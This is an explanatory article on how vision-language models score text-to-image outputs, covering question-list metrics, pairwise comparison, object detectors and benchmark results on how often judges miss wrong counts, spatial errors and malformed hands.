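# What vision-language judges fail to see when they score generated images

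## How does a vision-language model score a generated image?

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Its developers need to know how good the pictures are, both to compare generators on a benchmark and to train the next version. Human grading is slow and expensive, and a benchmark may contain thousands of prompts, so researchers increasingly use vision-language models, which are language models that accept images as well as text. A vision-language model used this way is called a *judge*. It receives a prompt and one or more generated images, and it returns a score, a verdict or a choice.

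Judges sometimes give full marks to images with the wrong number of objects, a misspelled sign or a hand with an extra finger. A *defect* is anything visibly wrong in a generated image. A *blind spot* is a kind of defect that people reliably see but a judge regularly fails to mark down. To see how a blind spot can arise, suppose the prompt is "a woman holding a cup", and the generator returns a realistic picture that matches it, except that one of the woman's hands has six fingers.

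### From pixels to an answer

Researchers have built many judges on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, and its design is typical. Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes three components: a vision encoder, a merger and a language model.

Preprocessing first resizes the image so that its height and width are multiples of 28 pixels. The vision encoder then splits the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. The encoder combines information across patches, but only four of its 32 layers connect every patch with every other. The rest work within windows of at most 8 by 8 patches. The merger then combines the vectors of four adjacent patches into one *visual token*, a vector of the size that the language model uses for words. Each token covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels, so the woman's hand reaches the language model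 as only a few tokens, and very few if the hand is small.

Qwen3-VL, described in the Qwen Team's later *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), keeps the same three parts and still merges four patches into one token. It adds a side route that feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first layers of the language model. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) reports that InternVL3 and Gemma-3 instead resize every image to one fixed size, so a large picture yields no more tokens than a small one.

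The language model then processes one sequence containing the visual tokens, the prompt and the grading instruction. It computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the sequence, and repeats until the answer is complete. A judge's score comes either from the text the model writes or from the probabilities.

In LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, the visual tokens come before the question, and each token depends only on the tokens before it. The question therefore cannot change how the model encodes the image, as Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*. The tokens for the woman's hand are the same whether the question is about anatomy or lighting, though the model can draw on different tokens when it answers. Lin and colleagues trained their own model, CLIP-FlanT5, in which the question and image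 influence each other.

### A score for one image

In the most common arrangement, *single-image scoring*, the judge grades one image on its own. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026), which tested four large models as judges, describes several ways to write the instruction. The simplest contains only the prompt and the image. Others add a rubric that defines each grade, separate grades for axes such as prompt match and visual quality, or both. The judge returns its grade or grades with a written justification.

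The score for the image of the woman with the cup depends heavily on this instruction. If it asks only how well the image matches the prompt, from 1 to 10, a 10 is defensible because the image shows a woman holding a cup. If it also asks for a visual quality score, the judge can at least mark the image down for the sixth finger.

Numeric grades are also rather unstable. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL five times on identical inputs and measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 for perfect agreement. On one set of human-annotated images, alpha was 0.73 when grades for single images were converted into preferences between images, and 0.86 when the model compared images directly. *GEditBench v2* (2026), a benchmark for image editing, reports that judges trained to give absolute scores tend to give similar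 scores to everything when the images are unlike their training data. Verbal grades may work better than numeric ones. *MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that judges gave more accurate and steadier feedback on a verbal scale, though it tested models that are now two years old.

A finer-grained score comes from a yes/no question. The judge need not write out its answer, because the developer can read the probabilities of the two answer tokens and compute

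p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

If the model assigns 0.60 to "yes", 0.20 to "no" and the remaining 0.20 to other words, the score is 0.75. Two images that both receive the answer "yes" can still differ in this score, which a grade in whole points would hide. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the formula. They ask the model whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts, the usual term in this literature for malformed parts, and use the share of probability that falls on "no" as the score. The sixth finger can lower the score under that question, but "yes" is still the right answer when the question is whether the image shows a woman holding a cup.

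### Lists of questions from the prompt

Vision-language judges replaced CLIPScore, the standard automatic measure in the early 2020s. CLIPScore turns the prompt and the image into one vector each and measures how closely the vectors align. It takes little compute, but it is bad at judging counts and who does what to whom. For example, Lin and colleagues note that it confuses a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse.

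Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, replaced the single comparison with a list of questions. A language model extracts the elements of the prompt and writes two questions for each, one with the answer "yes" and one with the element itself as the answer. Another language model, which has only the text of the prompt, then answers the same questions, and the method discards those on which the two disagree. A model that can answer questions about images takes the surviving questions, and the score is the fraction it answers as expected. Worked out by hand for the running example, the list looks roughly like this:

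| Element | Question | Expected answer | Answer for the six-fingered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman | Is there a woman? | yes | yes |
| woman | Who is in the picture? | a woman | a woman |
| holding | Is the woman holding the cup? | yes | yes |
| holding | What is the woman doing with the cup? | holding it | holding it |
| cup | Is there a cup? | yes | yes |
| cup | What is the woman holding? | a cup | a cup |

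All six answers match, so the image scores 1.0, the same as an image with a normal hand. Even a flawless question-answering model would produce this score, because none of the questions are about fingers.

*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023), the successor to TIFA, made this an explicit rule by requiring that the questions cover everything in the prompt and "only the contents of the prompt". Each question must concern a single fact, no two may overlap, and the method arranges them in a graph of dependencies. For the example, this leaves three questions: whether there is a woman, whether there is a cup, and whether she is holding it. If the answer about the cup is "no", the method skips the question about holding, since models sometimes deny that an object exists and then describe it. To check the quality of the questions, Cho and colleagues compared them with what human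 annotators had found in 30 prompts, and 92.2% of the questions matched. A question about the woman's fingers would count as an error by this measure.

This was a reasonable way to measure whether the image is faithful to the text, but it means a high score carries no information about the hand.

Lin and colleagues had another objection to the lists, which was that the automatic questions can become nonsense on complicated prompts ("is the someone happy?"). Their measure, VQAScore, puts the entire prompt into one question, "Does this figure show 'a woman holding a cup'? Please answer yes or no". The score is the probability of "yes", without dividing by the sum of the probabilities of "yes" and "no". In the numerical example above, the score would be 0.60, compared with 0.75 for the divided version.

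Neither approach is consistently better. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) re-ran both on the same recent model, Qwen3.5-27B, and measured the rank correlation between their scores and human ratings, where 1 means identical order. On GenAI-Bench, a collection of difficult prompts with human ratings, VQAScore reached 0.70 and Davidsonian Scene Graph 0.55. On the ratings that Hu and colleagues collected, a version of TIFA that uses probabilities did slightly better than VQAScore, 0.76 against 0.74.

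Question lists have a second flaw, which is that the expected answer is nearly always "yes". A few lines of code that print "yes" would score well without any image, as *What makes a good metric?* (2024) remarks, so a high score may partly reflect a model's habit of agreeing. The assumption also breaks down when a prompt excludes something. Take "a table with no cup" and the question "Is there a cup?". A correct image earns the answer "no", which the method counts as a failure. On a test of such negated descriptions Ramos and colleagues found 19% accuracy for the probability version of TIFA. Their remedy is to have the model answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt alone, and to score the agreement:

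p(yes from image) × p(yes from prompt) + p(no from image) × p(no from prompt).

If both answers are "no" with probability 0.9 and "yes" with probability 0.1, the table gives a score of 0.82, whereas always expecting "yes" would have given 0.1. Accuracy on the negated descriptions rose to 88%. The questions still come from the prompt, so none of them covers the woman's hand.

### A choice between two images

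In *pairwise comparison* the judge receives the prompt with two images and picks the better one. Models often do this better than they score single images. When Li and colleagues had a Qwen3-VL model score each generated image separately, it agreed with human choices 49.1% of the time, about the same as random guessing. When the same model compared the two images directly, agreement rose to 60.5%. On one test of edited images, the same change raised it from 58.3% to 83.7%. Khan and colleagues also found comparison the most reliable method and single-image scoring the weakest. They ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the images, because a judge may favour whichever comes first.

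If the other image shows a woman with a normal hand, comparing them directly may reveal the difference, especially when the instruction asks about overall quality. If the instruction asks only which image matches the prompt better, the hand may not affect the choice, because both images match. When both images have a six-fingered hand, the judge still picks a winner. A choice doesn't measure absolute quality, so a benchmark score requires combining many choices into a ranking. Li and colleagues do this with the Elo system used in chess.

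In *reference-guided scoring*, a less common method, the judge grades the generated image by comparing it with a known good one. However, most open-ended prompts have no such reference image.

### Two kinds of defect

The example shows two different ways an image can be wrong. It can contradict the prompt, for instance by showing four dogs instead of three, or a cup on top of the table instead of under it. It can also contain malformed content that is wrong whatever the prompt, such as a sixth finger, a chair leg that ends in mid-air or a shadow that points towards the lamp. Hu and colleagues treated the two separately, as alignment and image quality, and built TIFA to evaluate only alignment.

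Chen and colleagues made the same division when they built test pairs for judges. Alignment covered objects, attributes, actions, positions and counts, while quality covered blur and distorted faces, limbs and objects. The same type of error can fall into either category, depending on the prompt. A sixth finger is a wrong count, but it is a quality error if the prompt was "a woman holding a cup", because it contradicts nothing in the prompt. A misspelled sign is an alignment error if the prompt specified the wording, and a quality error if the generator added the sign by itself.

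How to interpret a judge's score depends on what the judge was asked. A judge asked only whether an image matches its prompt can correctly pass a six-fingered hand, and a better instruction could fix that gap. If the judge still passes the hand when asked directly about malformed parts, it has a blind spot.

### Recall, specificity and ties

*Recall* is the share of defective images that a judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of defect-free images that it doesn't flag. Both are needed to measure how well a judge detects defects, because a judge can get perfect recall by flagging every image, or perfect specificity by flagging none.

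Real judges come close to these extremes. In *SalArt-VQA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models whether an image contained a clearly visible structural defect. They used 475 generated images with a defect that human annotators had verified, and 356 ordinary photographs as the sound images. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a recall of 99.4% but a specificity of 50.3%, so it reported defects in about half of the photographs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged none of the photographs and only 4.6% of the defective images. Three human raters averaged 100% recall and 99.5% specificity on the same task. A judge's specificity could differ on sound generated images, but Zhang and colleagues had good reason to use photographs, because a generated image that looks sound may have some other small flaw.

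When a judge gives scores instead of flags, the failure to look for is a *tie*, where a sound image and a defective one get the same score. The cleanest test uses a *minimal pair*, two images that are ideally alike except for one known defect. Khan and colleagues made such pairs by editing an error into a good image, and counted an unchanged score as a miss.

Hong and colleagues instead paired a well-formed image with a malformed one for each prompt, 202 pairs in all, and gave half a point for a tie. One of the models they tested, a fine-tuned vision-language model that checks whether an image matches its prompt, scored the well-formed image higher in 39 pairs, lower in 14, and the same in 149. Its accuracy by their rule is 0.56, which is close to chance because it tied on most pairs. Hong and colleagues read the ties as insensitivity to structural defects, which is the right reading for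 training purposes. But the model's task was to check the prompt, so a tie is the expected result when both images match the prompt.

### Scores as rewards

A score becomes a *reward* when developers use it to select a generator's outputs or to train the generator. In reinforcement learning, the generator produces images, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring images more likely. The judge's blind spots can therefore carry over into the generator. In a system from January 2026, for example, Hong and colleagues trained the small generator Janus-Pro-1B with T2I-R1, an existing training method whose rewards come from a model of human preferences, an object detector and two models that check the image against the prompt. They added another reward by putting their artifact question to Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

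## Do judges notice wrong counts, positions and attributes?

An image can contradict the prompt "three red mugs left of a green book" by showing four mugs, by putting the mugs to the right of the book, or by showing green mugs and a red book. The colour swap is a failure of *attribute binding*, which means giving each property in the prompt, such as a colour, shape or material, to the object it belongs to. An automatic check can easily overlook a binding failure, because the image with swapped colours still contains mugs, a book, something red and something green.

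### The arithmetic of a question list

A judge that works through a list of yes/no questions would ask roughly these five about the example:

1. Are there three mugs?
2. Are the mugs red?
3. Is there a book?
4. Is the book green?
5. Are the mugs to the left of the book?

Suppose the judge answers five yes/no questions about each image, and a single "no" fails the image. If it answers each question correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right 0.9^5 = 59% of the time, so it rejects 41% of the images that are entirely correct. But it passes an image with one defect only if it misses that defect and answers the other four questions correctly, which happens 0.1 × 0.9^4 = 6.6% of the time.

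*AtelierEval* (2026) checked a judge against expert labels on 360 prompt-image pairs and reports accuracy above 90% on questions about the image, so the figure of 90% is realistic. The assumption that a judge errs equally often in both directions is less realistic.

In *KnowVis*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview check 480 generated images against lists of statements and compared its verdicts with human labels. Their prompts test knowledge of the world (one is for the gate of a Japanese shrine), but the statements resemble the five questions above, covering whether an object is present, has a certain attribute, or stands in a certain relation to something else. An image passes only if every required statement holds.

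The judge's verdicts on single statements matched the human labels 94.5% of the time, but it caught only 80% of the statements that people had marked as false. The published figures imply that it wrongly rejected just 2% of the true ones. At these rates, a list of five questions would pass a perfect image 91% of the time and an image with one defect 18% of the time. The actual results for whole images were similar. The judge passed 15% of the images that people had failed and failed about 7% of those they had passed. So the main danger with this judge is that it misses defects, although the simple calculation with 90% suggested that it would be too harsh.

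When Yu and colleagues repeated the evaluation with the same model and settings, the model caught 74% of the false statements, down from 80%. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 73% and GPT-5.5 caught 69%.

### Asking without giving the answer away

A yes/no question also reveals the expected answer to the judge. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by asking open questions and having a second model compare the answers with the prompt. For the mugs, the language model Llama 3 would receive the prompt and a template for the type of error under test, then write a question such as "How many mugs are there?" (The template for counts repeats its question three times.) The vision-language model Molmo would answer from the image, and Llama 3 would compare that answer with the prompt. If Molmo reported four mugs, the image would fail. The procedure outputs a pass or fail, a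 score for ranking images, and a short explanation.

Hayes and colleagues analysed user complaints to draw up the benchmark's 27 failure modes. Several concern objects and their arrangement: counts, matching colours, shapes and textures to the right objects, spatial relations, relative size, and perspective. Others concern text, anatomy, physics, cause and effect, negation, human actions, emotions, social relations, abstract concepts and mixtures of styles. One tests reversals of the usual order, such as a unicorn riding a man. The team wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each mode, ran them through Flux and four versions of Stable Diffusion, and had a person label whether each image showed the failure.

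The pipeline's verdicts agreed with the human labels 67.4% of the time on average. VQAScore, the single-question measure from Lin and colleagues, agreed 57.7% of the time with a score threshold of 0.9. Its agreement was highest on colour binding (84%) and lowest on text (less than 30%). The pipeline came close to human performance on counts and long text, but it disagreed with people on more than half of the images in the "surreal" mode, which Hayes and colleagues acknowledge is partly a matter of taste.

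These rates are hard to interpret unless we know how often the generators succeeded. If people rejected every image in a category, a judge that rejected everything would agree with them perfectly. The table below averages the human verdicts over the five generators and shows the agreement a judge would reach by always giving the more common verdict.

| Failure mode | Sample question | Images people accepted | Agreement from one constant verdict |
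|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | Count how many apples are there? | 0% | 100% |
| Colour binding | What color is the sheep? | 84% | 84% |
| Texture binding | What is the texture of the boat? | 44% | 56% |
| Shape binding | What shape is the cloud? | 35% | 65% |
| Spatial relations | Describe the spatial relations of the objects | 25% | 75% |

None of the five generators produced an acceptable image for the counting prompts, so we can't tell from the near-human result on counts whether the judge would pass an image with the right number of objects. On colour binding, a judge that passed every image would score 84%, the same as VQAScore. Across all 27 modes, people accepted about a third of the images, so a judge that rejected every image would agree with them about 67% of the time, which is also the pipeline's average.

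The last two matches may be partly coincidence. Hayes and colleagues say they compared only prompts on which at least one generator succeeded and at least one failed, which changed the mix of good and bad images. But that restriction would also have removed every counting prompt, so it is unclear which images the counting result is based on. In a separate test of the vision-language models on 750 prompts each, Molmo matched the human labels 76.5% of the time, InternVL3 75.5% and Pixtral 74.2%. These rates are more encouraging, though still some way from reliable.

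The evidence for withholding the prompt is better, though less precise. For certain failure modes, Hayes and colleagues saw performance drop when they also showed the vision-language model the original prompt, because it became more likely to confirm that the image matched. They also give an example of how a measure given the whole prompt can misrank images. For the prompt "A person hitting a hard drum that has sand on the drum", a correct image should show sand flying up, and only one of the five images did. VQAScore gave that image 0.909, below two incorrect images that scored 0.967 and 0.954.

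*Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026), which tests open models as counters on 2,280 images, also withholds the requested number. The model is told to count only the visible objects of the requested kind, and it may reject an image instead of returning a count. Rejection is a sensible option, since people accepted only 2,087 of the images as valid. Many other instructions still include the expected answer. The one in *Think, Plan, Paint* (2026) gives 4 points if the object is there with the right colour, 3 if the colour is mostly right, 2 if it is wrong and 1 if the object is missing. This still catches the swapped mugs and book, because the judge grades one object at a time and a red book would earn 2 points.

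### Colours are easier than counts and positions

Pass rates don't show whether a measure ranks better images above worse ones. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve automatic measures with human scores on 2,400 generated images in eight categories. The table gives the rank correlation with the human scores for the best measure in each category, for VQAScore and for CLIPScore.

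| Category | Best measure | Its correlation | VQAScore | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | DA Score | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Texture | ImageReward | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Complex prompts | VQAScore | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Actions and interactions | HPS | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Position in the picture plane | VQAScore | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Number | TIFA | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Shape | ImageReward | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
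| Position in depth | Davidsonian Scene Graph | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

DA Score checks whether each object has its attributes, which tests binding directly. It is the best measure for colour but scores only 0.32 for position in the picture plane and 0.30 for position in depth. TIFA is the best for number but scores only 0.20 for depth. ImageReward and HPS use no questions and are trained on people's choices between images, yet they match or beat the question-based measures in several categories. A developer who uses one measure for all prompts will therefore check some kinds of error well and others poorly.

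Kasaei and colleagues also found that scores from question-based measures cluster near 1.0. These measures therefore give little basis for choosing between two high-scoring images, even when the images differ in ways people notice.

The absolute numbers are probably out of date, because the images came from early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, and the measures used question-answering models that are now several generations old. But recent judges still do worse on relations than on other checks. In the test by Yu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview agreed with people on 89.3% of 774 statements about relations between objects, compared with 94.5% overall.

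### How a strong judge goes wrong

Yu and colleagues also sorted their judge's mistakes into two groups. The first contains errors in perception or reasoning, where the judge misreads orientation, coordinates, text, graphics or structure. The second contains cases where the judge's standards are stricter or more lenient than people's.

The judge misread an orientation when it checked the statement that a bride's back is facing a group of women. In the image, she has her back to the viewer and faces the women, who stand in the background looking towards her. The judge noted that her back was to the "audience", treated the viewer as part of the scene, and passed the statement. In another case, it approved the placement of two marker points on a graph after misjudging their coordinates.

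The over-strict verdicts mostly concern text. In one image, a character held a nautical chart covered in meaningless letters, so the judge marked an optional statement about added text as failed. Yu and colleagues considered the letters decoration and the verdict too harsh.

For counts, the lenient verdicts are more worrying. The judge tended to pass a statement once it had found one instance that satisfied it, even if other instances in the image didn't. An image with three red mugs and a fourth, blue one could therefore pass the question about colour. If the list has no separate question about the exact number, the extra mug doesn't lower the score. Yu and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They propose explicit checks for number, duplicates and consistency, but have not yet added them.

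Some of the apparent mistakes may be disputed cases. When five people independently labelled 288 of the statements, they all agreed on only 82.6% of them. The mistakes also had little effect on the ranking of generators. When Yu and colleagues corrected the judge's errors on 50 images from five generators, only the second and third places changed. A ranking averages over many images, so a judge can be good enough for a benchmark and still misjudge many individual images. Those errors matter more when the scores are used as rewards, because each image's score counts.

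### Whose left?

The difficulty with the bride is a general one, because "left", "right", "facing" and "behind" depend on a point of view. This hardly matters for the mugs, because a book lying on a table has no obvious left side of its own and most people will use the viewer's left. But a person or a car has its own left side, which can be the opposite of the viewer's.

*Human-Centric Image Captioning with Subject-Centered Spatial Understanding* (2026) reports that current multimodal models are weakest on space and orientation when they describe pictures of people, especially where the correct description takes the subject's own perspective. Image generators have the same weakness. In *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (2026), they got 63.0% to 64.5% of relations right from the viewer's perspective, but only 36.4% to 46.5% when the relation followed the object's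 own front, back, left or right. The gap was largest for left and right, at about 26 percentage points each. If the prompt is "a dog on the woman's left", a generator may put the dog on the viewer's left, and a judge with the same tendency would approve it.

Judges do better on ordinary spatial questions. *Everything in Its Place* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-72B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with five human annotators, who answered ten multiple-choice questions about each image without seeing the prompt. The 200 images all came from one generator, Qwen-Image. All three models agreed well with the annotators, Gemini 2.5 Pro most closely. Agreement was lower on questions that required spatial reasoning than on those about simpler aspects of the scene.

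### Counting with an object detector

Developers can also leave the counting to an object detector, a model that takes an image and the name of an object and marks every instance it finds with a box and a confidence value. The count is the number of boxes above a chosen confidence. A short program can check "left of" by comparing the boxes' horizontal positions. The detector marks objects individually instead of estimating a number from the whole scene, and the method is the same for three mugs as for thirty.

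Detectors miscount too. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) tested three of them on composite images containing a known number of objects in a clean grid. The table shows how often each returned exactly the right number.

| Detector | 12 objects | 20 objects | 30 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 90% | 83% | 83% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 75% | 40% |
| OWLv2 | 69% | 60% | 40% |

These conditions are favourable, particularly for SAM 3, because the test used only types of object that SAM 3 had already been shown to find. On three sets without that filter, SAM 3 counted zero objects in 16% to 23% of the composites, mostly for a few types of object. So it typically fails by missing a whole category rather than by being off by one or two. It also counted fewer objects than people did in crowded generated images, so *Same Layout, Different Count* uses human counts to compare generators.

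Combining detectors helps with counting. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) pools three detectors after calibrating their confidence values, and gives uncertain boxes less weight. A study with human counts on 14,400 images supports the resulting score for requests of up to 50 objects. The benchmark goes up to 100, and the study doesn't support the score above 50, but the generators tested were already weak in that range.

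The published figures for judges and detectors come from different images, so they don't show which counts better overall. For large numbers of ordinary, clearly separated objects, the detector seems the safer choice, since its accuracy at 12 to 50 objects has at least been tested directly. For two or three objects, a good judge may do just as well, and it can also count objects a detector has no category for. A detector would avoid the lenient verdicts that Yu and colleagues found, because it counts the fourth mug whatever its colour.

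Detectors are of little use for the rest of the prompt. Two overlapping boxes show that a woman and a cup are close together, but not that she is holding it. A box doesn't show which way a person is facing, so it can't settle a question about the person's own left. A style such as watercolour has no box, and colour requires another model to classify the colour inside each box. A sensible approach to the mugs would be to count and locate them with a detector, and to ask a judge about the colour of each mug and the book separately, without naming the colour in the question.

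## Do judges notice malformed hands, limbs and objects?

Questions drawn from the prompt don't catch a sixth finger or a chair leg that ends in mid-air. An object detector doesn't help either, because it will still find a hand and a chair. To catch such defects, a developer has to ask the judge directly whether something in the image is malformed. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues asked 20 models that question about images whose defects people find obvious. Sixteen of the models flagged fewer than half of the defective images.

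### One clear defect in each image

Their benchmark, SalArt-VQA, consists of 950 images and 3,681 multiple-choice questions. Half of the images, 475, contain a defect.

Most of the defective images (356) came straight from a generator. The team produced about 13,000 images, mainly with Imagen 4, Midjourney and FLUX.2 klein, and kept only those with one prominent defect that annotators could locate and describe. The prompts were ordinary photo captions that never asked for a defect, but the team favoured scenes where generators often fail, such as crossed limbs, reflections and bodies partly hidden behind a barrier.

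The other 119 defective images belong to minimal pairs. To make each pair, the team took a generated image, masked a hand, a foot or part of a face, and had a second model repaint only that area. The repainting prompt described the scene and did not mention errors, so the defects are the repainting model's own mistakes. Annotators kept a result only if it contained a single clear defect and the rest of the image looked unchanged. The unedited original is the control.

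The last 356 images are real photographs that resemble the generated ones in subject, pose and layout. Three reviewers had to agree on every item before it entered the benchmark.

The defects fall into five main groups:

- a wrong number of small parts, such as fingers, teeth or wheels
- parts that merge, intersect or attach in the wrong place
- a single part that is warped or smeared
- a body with an impossible overall structure, such as an extra leg
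- a scene that breaks the laws of physics or contains garbled text

The model receives four questions about a defective image, each in a separate call, so it can't use one answer to produce the next:

1. Does the image contain a salient defect?
2. Which of these regions contains it?
3. Which of the boxes drawn on the image contains it?
4. Which of these descriptions fits it?

Questions 2 to 4 offer four candidate answers and "none of these". The wrong answers are plausible, such as the right defect on the wrong person. One image shows a man holding a banana, with extra fingers on his left hand. The wrong descriptions include misshapen pupils and an unnaturally smooth banana. When the team asked several models an open question about this image, the models flagged it, but most pointed to the wrong place, such as the end of the banana, and none described the extra fingers correctly.

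### Recall and specificity side by side

The table repeats the earlier figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the three human raters, and adds five more of the 20 models. It also adds a column for the images on which a judge got all four answers right.

| Judge | Recall | Specificity on photographs | All four answers right on a defective image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 50.3% | 53.3% |
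| Gemma-4-31B | 86.3% | 68.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 93.3% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 96.6% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 100% | 1.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.4% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Human raters | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, has the best balance on the yes/no question. Size doesn't predict the result within the Qwen3-VL family either. The versions with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters had recalls of 0.4%, 18.3% and 1.5% when they answered immediately. Recall rose to 3.8%, 22.5% and 7.8% when they reasoned first, which is still too low to be useful.

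A judge with high recall can still be wrong about what the defect is or where it is. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only 0.6% of the defective images on the yes/no question, but it chose a wrong description for another 18.9%. For a further 27.2%, it chose the right description but the wrong region or box. These errors don't matter if the judge only has to discard bad images, but if its explanation goes to an editing model that is supposed to repair the hand, the editor may work on the wrong part of the image.

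No type of defect was hardest for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all four questions correctly for 64% of the violations of physics, identity or text but only 42% of the warped or smeared parts. Claude Opus 4.6's best category was warped parts, at 20%, and it scored 8% on impossible bodies. For 148 of the 475 defective images, none of the 20 models got all four answers right.

Zhang and colleagues also tested three models designed to mark the flawed area of an image, and these weren't much better at locating it. The best, LEGION, picked the correct box on fewer than half of the defective images, and the other two performed close to chance.

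### Photographs are an easier control than generated images

Zhang and colleagues asked only questions 2 to 4 about the unedited originals. They left out the yes/no question because an original may have some other small flaw. The correct answer to all three questions is "none of these", because the originals lack the defect that the candidate answers refer to. The table shows how often each judge gave that answer to all three questions about an image.

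| Judge | Real photographs | Unedited generated originals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.7% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.3% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.8% | 20.2% |
| GLM-4.6V | 97.5% | 84.9% |
| Human raters | 99.5% | 99.2% |

Flash Lite's results depended heavily on the question. When asked whether a photograph had a defect, it answered no 93.3% of the time. When asked where the defect was, it made at least one false choice for 84% of the same photographs, even though "none of these" was an option. Asking a judge to list what is wrong will probably produce similar false reports.

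The result for Claude Opus 4.6 is more worrying, because the model looked well calibrated on photographs. It rejected all the false claims for 96.3% of the photographs but for only one of the 119 original generated images. A likely reason is the instruction, which tells the model to treat any image it considers a real photograph as free of defects. The model can therefore answer correctly on a photograph just by recognising it as one, whereas it has to inspect the hands in a generated image.

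Undetected flaws in the originals probably explain few of these answers, if any, since the human raters rejected the same claims almost every time. So a judge's specificity may be a good deal higher on photographs than on well-formed generated images, which are the images it would screen.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the answer options alone revealed the correct answer. They repeated question 4 for all 950 images without showing any of them, and added the option "no image was provided". GPT-5.4 chose that option every time. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it 32.1% of the time and otherwise picked one of the ordinary answers. Those picks matched the correct answer for only 19.6% of the images, and more than half of the matches were "none of these". The options alone therefore don't reveal the defect, but Claude Opus 4.6 will still make claims about images it hasn't seen.

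### What the figures mean for screening

Suppose a developer uses a judge to discard defective images, and 10% of the images are defective. The share of the judge's flags that are correct depends on three numbers: the share of defective images d, the recall r and the specificity s. It equals

r × d / (r × d + (1 − s) × (1 − d)).

For 1,000 images, 100 of them defective, the published recall and specificity give these results:

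| Judge | Images flagged | Of these, defective | Share of flags that are correct | Defective images that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 547 | 99 | 18% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 144 | 83 | 58% | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48 | 48 | 100% | 52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 95 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro removes almost every defective image but also discards about half of the sound ones. That can be acceptable if replacements are easy to generate and a missed defect would be serious. GPT-5.4 misses 95% of the defects, so screening with it barely improves a set of images. Flash Lite is the most practical of the four, but more than 40% of the images it flags are sound.

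The last two figures for the share of flags that are correct are optimistic. Claude Opus 4.6 raised no false alarms on 356 photographs, but its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.8%. If it wrongly flagged 5% of well-formed generated images, only 51% of its flags would be correct. If Flash Lite wrongly flagged 20% of them, its share of correct flags would fall from 58% to 32%.

The 10% defect rate is also an assumption, and the real rate varies widely. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, had Gemini 3 Pro check images for 500 prompts about difficult gestures, poses and contact between people and objects. It found anatomical errors in 42% of the images from the generator FLUX.1 and 87% of those from the older SDXL. If 42% of the images were defective, 59% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's flags and 90% of Flash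 Lite's would be correct. If only 2% were defective, the figures would be 4% and 20%. A judge whose flags are mostly correct on a weak generator can therefore produce mostly false alarms on a strong one.

A benchmark compares how often the judge flags each generator's images. If one generator produces 10 percentage points more defective images than another, their flag rates differ by 10 × (r + s − 1) points, where r is the judge's recall and s its specificity, as long as both are the same for the two generators. This gives 7.7 points for Flash Lite, 5.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 4.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.5 for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are about equally informative, although one flags far too many images and the other far too few. With GPT-5.4, a real difference between generators would be very hard to detect.

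### Does a low recall mean the judge can't see the defect?

The first question defines a salient defect as an "obvious abnormality that stands out more than minor, weak, or debatable imperfections". It also instructs the model not to answer "yes" merely because an image looks generated or slightly imperfect. A cautious model could detect a strange hand but not count it as a salient defect. It could also mistake a realistic generated image for a photograph, in which case the instruction requires a "no".

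Some evidence suggests that judges can recognize defects they don't report. Of the defective images, Qwen3.5-35B flagged 20.6% but picked the right description of the defect for 51.6%, when guessing would give about 20%. Most of its correct choices were for images it hadn't flagged. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-5.4 and conclude that the yes/no question measures how willing a model is to report a defect as well as whether it perceives one.

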